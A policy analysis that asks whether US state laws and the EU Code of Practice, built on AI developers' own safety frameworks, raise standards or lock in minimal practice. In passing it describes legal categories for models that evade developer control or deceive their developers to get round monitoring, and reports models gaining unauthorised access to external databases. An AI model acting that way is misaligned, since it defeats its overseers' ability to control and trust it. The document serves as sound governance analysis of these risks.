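# Laws built on AI developers' own safety frameworks: do they raise the floor or lock in minimal practice?

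## How companies' voluntary safety frameworks became the basis of law

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, what safeguards those abilities trigger, and who makes the decisions. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since 2025, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have made them compulsory for the largest developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts a similar duty on the companies that sign it. In every case, the company writes much of the content itself.

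Supporters of basing laws on companies' own safety frameworks expect this to bring careless developers closer to the practices of more careful ones. Critics fear that it gives legal standing to rules the companies chose for themselves, and that companies that promised the least will face the least legal risk.

### From a test to a decision on release

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how a framework works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps in some detail. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this version by August 2026.

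OpenAI's process starts with a test of how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Staff use a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for a way around refusals, and give it the best supporting software they have. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The company runs automated tests first and, if those leave doubt, can turn to slower methods, such as trials with human experts or studies in a real laboratory.

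OpenAI then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021, so it still counts even if another company's recent chatbot could give the same help.

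Before OpenAI releases a model over the threshold, the model needs misuse safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using it for serious harm. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and limit access. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

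In the last step, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators may take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, but no outside body has to agree to the decision.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through these steps in May 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling a would-be attacker's chance of success in some relevant areas. The company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter set of protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

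### Why a company has weak reasons to pay

Misuse safeguards cost money and do little for the paying customer. Amodei puts the cost of Anthropic's bioweapon filters at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models, and Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. The benefit goes to strangers who never learn that an attack was prevented, and a company that drops its filters saves their full cost while bearing only a small share of the added danger. Amodei calls this a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards but all end up worse off when they all do. He notes that some developers have no such filters and that no rule obliged the others to keep theirs.

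Amodei's argument is convenient for Anthropic, the company he runs, which would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs. But the economic reasoning is hard to fault. Developers have some selfish reasons to be careful, since a link to a mass killing would bring lawsuits and disgrace, but those reasons matter least to a company that thinks the danger is remote.

The frameworks show signs of this pressure. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic (2023) refused to measure risk relative to rivals' models, because a danger already created by other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable from its own. It said the purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's 2025 framework goes partly in the other direction. Under a clause headed "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable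 safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI also explains the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

### From Anthropic's policy to SB 53

Anthropic published that first policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level required stricter precautions than the one below, and Anthropic committed to pausing the training of larger models, or delaying their release, whenever the models' abilities exceeded its precautions. The policy set full requirements only for the levels Anthropic expected soon, and Anthropic was to write those for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It withdrew the pause commitment in February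 2026.

Governments took up the idea within a year. In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme case not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set these limits themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The commitments were voluntary, and a company that ignored them risked at most damage to its reputation. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria.

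California's legislature meanwhile tried a firmer approach. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut their models down, and would have exposed them to liability for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Its core requirements were milder than the opposition suggested. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the required safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it."

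Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But he accepted its main premise, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure. The two explanations are compatible, and the message left room for a bill on safety protocols with better evidence behind it.

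Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to supply that evidence. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published on 17 June. Under the motto "trust but verify", the group reasoned that because companies know most about their own models, the state should make them disclose what they know and then check it through outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an incident reporting system. The group took no position on any bill, but noted that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, much of it from the companies' own tests, and cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

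Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report. In July 2025 his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a way to codify the companies' existing voluntary commitments and so "establish a level playing field". The bill left out liability for catastrophic harm, the most disputed part of SB 1047. In late August, Transformer reported, legislators removed independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030, and raised the revenue above which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million a year. Transformer observed that without the audits the bill was more "trust" than "verify", since the state would learn of most violations only if someone inside a company reported them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis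 Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The governor had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the biggest models. SB 53 also applies only to the biggest developers, and it requires less of them than SB 1047 did. Its central obligation, carried over from every earlier stage, is that developers write a safety framework, publish it, and follow it.

### Adherence and adequacy

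A company can fail at safety in two ways that call for different remedies. In a failure of adherence, it breaks its own rules, for instance by releasing a model over the biological threshold before its Safety Advisory Group has reviewed the safeguards. In a failure of adequacy, it follows its rules, but they are too weak to keep the risk acceptable because the threshold is too high, the tests miss what a skilled attacker could extract, or the filters are easy to fool.

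The distinction between a framework's adequacy and a company's adherence to it predates the laws. At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to explain what part outsiders play in judging each. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) likewise scores a framework's effectiveness separately from the likelihood that the company will adhere to it, and adds a category for assurance, meaning whether third parties can confirm either.

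An official can check whether a developer follows its safety framework by comparing the document with the developer's conduct. To check whether the framework is adequate, someone must know how dangerous a model is and how much danger is tolerable, and regulators have no settled answer to either question. This is a large part of why lawmakers based laws on the companies' own frameworks. A law that requires developers to follow their frameworks can be in place years before anyone agrees on what makes a framework adequate. But a developer can fully comply with such a law by following a poor framework.

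A company's adherence to its framework can be checked only if its promises are clear. OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording across the twelve frameworks they scored, and it was so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a prosecutor would find a vague promise nearly as hard to enforce as no promise.

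### What "floor-raising" and "lock-in" can mean

Supporters of these laws mean several different things when they say the laws set a floor or level the playing field. The most modest claim is that every large developer must now have a framework. This is the easiest claim to establish, but also the least impressive, because SB 53 applies to a handful of companies and, as Transformer pointed out, most of them had already published something similar.

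A stronger claim is that these laws stop developers from quietly dropping their promises. Anthropic relied on it when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. On this view, the law is useful even if no framework improves, because it preserves commitments that competition would erode. However, a duty to publish does not by itself forbid a company from weakening its commitments, though it does require the company to do so openly.

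The most ambitious claim is that frameworks will become stronger and more alike once everyone can compare them, as developers with weak frameworks copy the strong ones. Courts might help with this. Transformer suggested that published policies could show judges and juries what counts as reasonable care in the industry, which would make a developer far below the norm easier to sue.

The worry about lock-in also takes several forms, some of which are compatible with some of the claims for a higher floor. For example, every developer might have a framework that contains very little. Critics argue that companies will promise little if they can be fined for breaking a promise, since lawyers would advise them to keep their commitments short and vague. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues measured is weak evidence for this, because the companies wrote those documents before SB 53 took effect.

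Another concern is that the best developers may lower their standards to what the law will accept, which would contradict the claim that the law holds developers to their promises. It would be hard to tell whether the law had caused such a decline, because competition also pushes developers to lower their standards. When Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, it pointed to rivals that had not matched its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

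The last form is political. A weak law may prevent a stronger one, because legislators think the matter is settled or because companies can point to the rule they already obey. The report by Bommasani and colleagues that led to SB 53 cites cigarettes as a precedent. The first American cigarette regulation, in 1966, required only one mild line of warning on the packet, and weaker federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. Similarly, in August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Amodei expects the reverse, that disclosure will produce the evidence lawmakers need to write narrower and stricter rules. He thinks the time for such rules on biological weapons may be close.

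## What the US state laws fix and what they leave to the company

In 2026 New York's legislature replaced its own RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53, and Illinois legislators took the same wording and added to it. SB 53 therefore deserves the closest reading. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces its full text.

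### Who has to comply

The act's duties fall on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. New York uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it excludes companies that only build products on somebody else's model.

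Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses last year's figure, a company whose revenue has only just passed that threshold can release a very capable model months before it has to write a framework.

Smaller frontier developers face light requirements. With each new model they must publish a short report giving their web address, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines applies only to large developers, so a smaller company would not be fined under it for ignoring these duties. The legislature acknowledged in the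 act's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Which dangers the law covers

The legislature did decide which dangers a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

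- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The oversight wording narrows the definition considerably. On a plain reading, a criminal who closely directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack does not create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, because a human is supervising the model. Developers may cover that danger in their frameworks, but the act does not require it.

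A limit on exclusions also makes the definition stricter. A developer can exclude the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. So a company cannot exclude its model's help with a pathogen on the ground that a rival's chatbot gives the same help. OpenAI's 2021 baseline already had a similar effect. However, SB 53 does not forbid OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause, which lets it lower its requirements after a rival's release. The act specifies which risks a framework must address, and the company decides how to address them.

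### What a framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. Five concern testing, release and internal use: capability thresholds, safeguards, review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The other five are national and international standards, updates to the framework, security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and internal governance.

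The verb "approaches" gives the company a lot of discretion. For example, the act requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and, when it releases a model, to disclose how far they were involved, but it does not require the developer to hire any. As far as the text goes, a company could describe a very sparing approach and then disclose that none were involved.

The table follows the steps of a release decision under SB 53.

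| Step | Who decides | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers the framework addresses | The law | At least the three kinds of catastrophic risk |
| Which tests to run | The company | A summary of the tests and their results by the day of release |
| Where the capability threshold lies | The company | A description of the thresholds the company uses |
| Which safeguards a threshold triggers | The company | A description of the company's approach |
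| Whether the safeguards suffice | The company | A description of how the company reviews this before release |
| Whether to release the model | The company | No approval and no waiting period |
| Whether to follow the framework | The law | Compliance, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| When to change the framework | The company | A yearly review; publication and reasons within 30 days of a material change |
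| How often to report on internal use | The company | Every three months, or another "reasonable schedule" of the company's choosing |
| What to black out in published documents | The company | One of the permitted grounds, such as trade secrets or public safety |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | No audit or inspection; the attorney general can sue |

Suppose two companies have models that would help a person with basic training make a known pathogen. The first set its threshold at that level of help, so it must apply the safeguards it promised or the attorney general can fine it. The second set its threshold higher, at the point where a model helps an expert design a new pathogen. Its model is below that threshold, so the company can release it with no special safeguards and still obey the framework duty, which leaves the more careful company at greater risk of a fine under the act.

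An official who thought the second framework was far too weak could rely on only a few clauses. One imposes a fine for failing to publish "a compliant document". The attorney general could argue that a framework with no serious threshold for biological weapons does not comply because it does not really describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk. That argument might succeed against a nearly empty document, but it would probably fail against a detailed one with a high threshold.

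The ban on false statements could also help. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its framework. So a company would break the law if it publicly called its safeguards sufficient while its own tests showed that they failed. But the ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company that makes no claim about sufficiency runs no legal risk under this clause.

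How much detail a framework needs is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the choices California has yet to make as implementation begins. (Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires.) The Office of Emergency Services has little formal power to settle the question, because SB 53 authorises it to issue regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that could stand in for California's own. It could publish guidance, and the attorney general could shape expectations by choosing which documents to challenge.

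### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act contains no test for the justification, so stating that competitors do less would satisfy the wording.

The 30 days start when the company changes its framework, so the public may learn of the change late. A company could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model under the looser rule on Tuesday, and explain the change almost a month later. Readers might notice sooner, because the report published with a model has to summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework. The act also does not make clear whether the published version of the framework or the newly adopted one binds the company in the meantime.

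Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, within two months of SB 53 taking effect. The act permits this kind of change as long as the company publishes it and gives reasons, but the duty to publish applies only if the company itself judges the change to be "material".

### Reports to the state

Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and sometimes never release them. SB 53's public reports do not cover this use, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The office cannot refuse the schedule, although the attorney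 general could presumably argue that an interval of several years was not reasonable. The act also lets the company's own framework determine how often it makes these assessments.

Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

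- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

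So if a foreign government copied a developer's model weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. It also seems that a developer would not have to report an agent that broke into another organisation's computers and injured nobody, unless the agent also deceived the developer or the damage was enormous. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases since the act passed.

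The public will see little of what the state receives. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report containing only anonymised and aggregated information. The office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

### Fines, lawsuits and whistleblowers

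The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. For the smallest company with a framework duty, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that released three models without the tests it had promised would owe one fine or three.

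Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. A victim, a competitor or an advocacy group has to persuade the attorney general to act, or rely on other law, such as ordinary negligence, which SB 53 leaves untouched. The act also does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are the exception to the rule about who may sue. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company has broken the act. This protection does not cover employees who go to a newspaper. If employees show that their disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Those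 who win can recover legal fees. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws, only California's lets employees bring such cases.

SB 53 also protects these employees when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A safety engineer could therefore report that a framework is too weak even if the company follows it perfectly. The attorney general could forward the report to the legislature or the governor, but could not fine the company for the weakness.

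Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, apart from such tips, enforcement will depend on press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as the national rule, but the statute supports this claim, since no clause gives an official the power to inspect a developer or order tests of a model. The same paper quotes Governor Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

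### What New York changed

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows it closely. The text the New York State Senate published has the same definitions, ten topics, 30-day rule and ban on misleading statements, and its legislative findings are nearly word for word the same.

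The main differences favour the state:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. In California they have 15 days.
- The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.
- A large developer can still ask for a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, but the state has to agree to it.
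- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. California's text lacks the words "in detail" and has the looser verb "approaches".

New York also gave the job to a financial regulator. An office within the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and the large developers will share its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and a contact person. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This resembles a registration, in that the office cannot refuse a filing because it dislikes the company's safety practice.

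The office's power to write rules may be more important. The office can issue regulations to implement the act and consider extra reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks or disclose more after an incident. An energetic office could use the words "in detail" to demand much fuller documents than California receives. But the rulemaking clause does not mention minimum safeguards or thresholds, and a developer would surely challenge a rule that imposed them. Unlike California's law, New York's new article has no section on whistleblower protection.

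### What Illinois added

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the audit and certain other duties delayed for a year. The framework duty also starts in 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois uses the 72-hour deadline and the same $1 million and $3 million fines as New York, keeps whistleblower protections, and requires the state's agreement to an unusual reporting schedule.

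Its main addition is an annual independent audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with proven competence, including access to people who know frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including passages the company redacted from its public documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

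At the end of the audit, the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and on any material departures from the requirements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state has no right to the unredacted version.

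This is a check on adherence, which California's law lacks. An auditor could find that a developer skipped a test it had promised, or that its safety team could not stop a release. But the audit covers compliance with the act, and the act lets the company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the company reviewed whether its safeguards were adequate, as its framework promised, without having to judge whether they were. Both companies in the example could therefore pass the audit.

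The developer also picks and pays the auditor. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it sets no standards for judging an AI safety framework and does not require any agency to approve auditors. The value of the audits will depend heavily on who offers them and what the first reports look like.

Illinois also prevents a weaker federal rule from replacing its audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some or all of their state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, the federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, it can replace the whole act, but only if it requires outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

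### What legislators took out

SB 53 lost its independent audit requirement before the Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025 gave the bill its final form, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The enacted text does not require audits, although the bill-tracking service LegiPlex has described the act as requiring them every year. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included an audit duty, but the final text does not.

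New York also dropped a clause that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The clause was in the version of RAISE that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, and California's SB 53 had no counterpart to it. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53, RAISE and a Michigan bill and found that all three centred on published safety protocols.

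Under this clause, a court could have found a developer at fault for releasing a dangerous model even if the company had fully followed its own framework, so setting a high threshold in that framework would not have protected it. But a developer could not have known in advance what a jury would call unreasonable, in a field where experts still disagree about how to measure the danger. Courts regularly apply "reasonable care" in other industries, but there they can usually draw on decades of accidents and established practice.

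Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who later passed them as a separate amendment. She signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire original article with the Californian text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the purpose as closer alignment with California.

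California's light law, SB 53, became the model for cutting back New York's stricter bill, which is some evidence for lock-in. It is not conclusive, because Governor Hochul might have demanded a weaker bill even without SB 53, and Illinois later used SB 53's text as a base for something stronger.

### How much of this was already practice

The content of the frameworks is almost entirely existing practice. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which describe frameworks as something "the major artificial intelligence developers have already voluntarily established". It complained that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to make it standardized or objective. It prescribes no common thresholds, tests or format, so two companies can describe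 the same ten topics in ways that can't be compared. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which will help only with the format.

SB 53 requires less in one respect than companies had already promised. In the Seoul commitments, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case, but a framework can satisfy SB 53 without specifying any point at which the company would stop development or deployment.

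John Bailey reads the three state laws in much the same way in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He groups their contents under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair reason to leave the content of the frameworks to companies for now, but it does not guarantee that what they write will be good enough.

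The state laws add enforcement and reporting duties around the frameworks. A company that breaks its own rules now risks a fine, and one that loosens them has to publish its reasons. State officials receive reports on incidents and internal use that companies previously had no general duty to send, and safety staff in California can sue if their employer punishes them for speaking up. In Illinois, an outside party will check from 2028 whether each large developer keeps its promises. These duties make it harder for a company that already had a serious framework to abandon it. A company that had none must now write one, but may set its thresholds as high as it likes.

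## What the EU Code of Practice adds

The laws in the three American states mainly require a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most advanced models to control the risks, and writing a framework under the Code of Practice is one accepted way to show that they do.

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable in the world and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers, whom the Act calls providers, must test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still breach Article 55 if those promises left a serious risk uncontrolled.

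The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test. The experts who drafted the Code's safety rules thought the threshold would soon be too low. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies and urged the European Commission to act before the threshold covered hundreds of models.

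The Code turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could still find that a company that followed the Code had broken the Act.

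### Biological risk, from the first assessment to release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out the safety rules. Like SB 53, it starts with a framework that the company writes, but it puts more limits on what the framework contains. The table shows those limits for chemical and biological weapons.

| Step | What the company decides | What limits the decision |
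|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Which risks to add to the Code's list | Four risks are compulsory, including chemical and biological weapons |
| Testing the model | Which tests to run | Tests must be at least state of the art, and outside evaluators take part unless an exception applies |
| Setting risk tiers | Where each tier begins | Tiers must rest on measurable abilities, and at least one must lie beyond the current model |
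| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | The judgement itself | A safety margin, and a written justification to the AI Office |
| Choosing safeguards | Which ones to use | They must be "appropriate" and hold up against attempts to defeat them |
| Protecting the weights | Which attackers to guard against | A detailed list of security measures, or equivalents |
| Releasing the model | Whether to release | No release while the company judges the risk unacceptable; no outside approval |

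A signatory must analyse four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The cyber category, unlike SB 53's, clearly includes help for human attackers. None of the four requires a minimum number of deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The company next writes scenarios of how the harm might happen and tests the model against them. Its testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. From the results, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

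The Code calls capability thresholds "risk tiers". A company must define tiers for the four compulsory risks, but for other risks it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It must describe which safeguards each tier would trigger and estimate when its models will reach the next one. The Code does not specify where to set the tiers.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that requiring companies to set these criteria in advance stops them from relaxing the criteria when a release is at stake. It does so only partly, because a signatory may update its framework. The signatory must then record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days. Under SB 53, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

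The two companies in the California example could both comply with SB 53 despite their different biological thresholds. Under the Code, the company with the higher threshold would have to justify to the AI Office its decision to accept the risk from a model that helps beginners. That would be hard, because the Code's description of biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

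Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a margin for tests that miss abilities and safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. SB 53 does not require a company to stop when it finds the risks unacceptable. But the Code lets each signatory judge the risks itself, so an optimistic company will stop later than a cautious one.

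The Code is much more specific about preventing theft of model weights than about preventing misuse. For misuse, it gives examples of safeguards, such as filters, refusal training and staged access, and leaves the choice to the company. Its security measures are as detailed as 256-bit encryption and background checks on staff, and a company that departs from them must achieve the same objectives in another way. These measures do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

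### What the AI Office and outside evaluators see

By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the company must explain in detail why it judges the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The company may black out only what national security law requires. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

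So the AI Office receives far more information than California's officials do, but the public may receive less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with some redactions, while the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, which none of the US state laws requires before a release. The Code allows two exceptions:

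- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.

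The exception for similar models should rarely help a developer with a new flagship model, which normally outscores the company's earlier models. The company also can't easily use a rival's chatbot as the reference model, because it must know the reference model's internal details, including its weights. The exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator is easier to exploit. A company that offered poor terms might get no suitable applicants, and the AI Office would learn of this from the company's own account.

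### How a state-of-the-art duty could raise the floor

The requirement to use the "state of the art" is the Code's main protection against companies that set themselves weak standards. It applies to the whole framework and to the tests, the modelling of how harm might occur and the estimates of risk. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks.

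Suppose one developer discovers that a model with mediocre scores on a biology questionnaire can coach a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure, and publishes a test that detects this ability. A second developer still relies on the questionnaire, the best method available a year earlier. The second developer must catch up when it updates its framework. If the new method casts serious doubt on its earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, it must also revise its report on a model already on the market. This raises standards without new legislation, much as environmental laws do when they base every plant's limits on what the best plants achieve.

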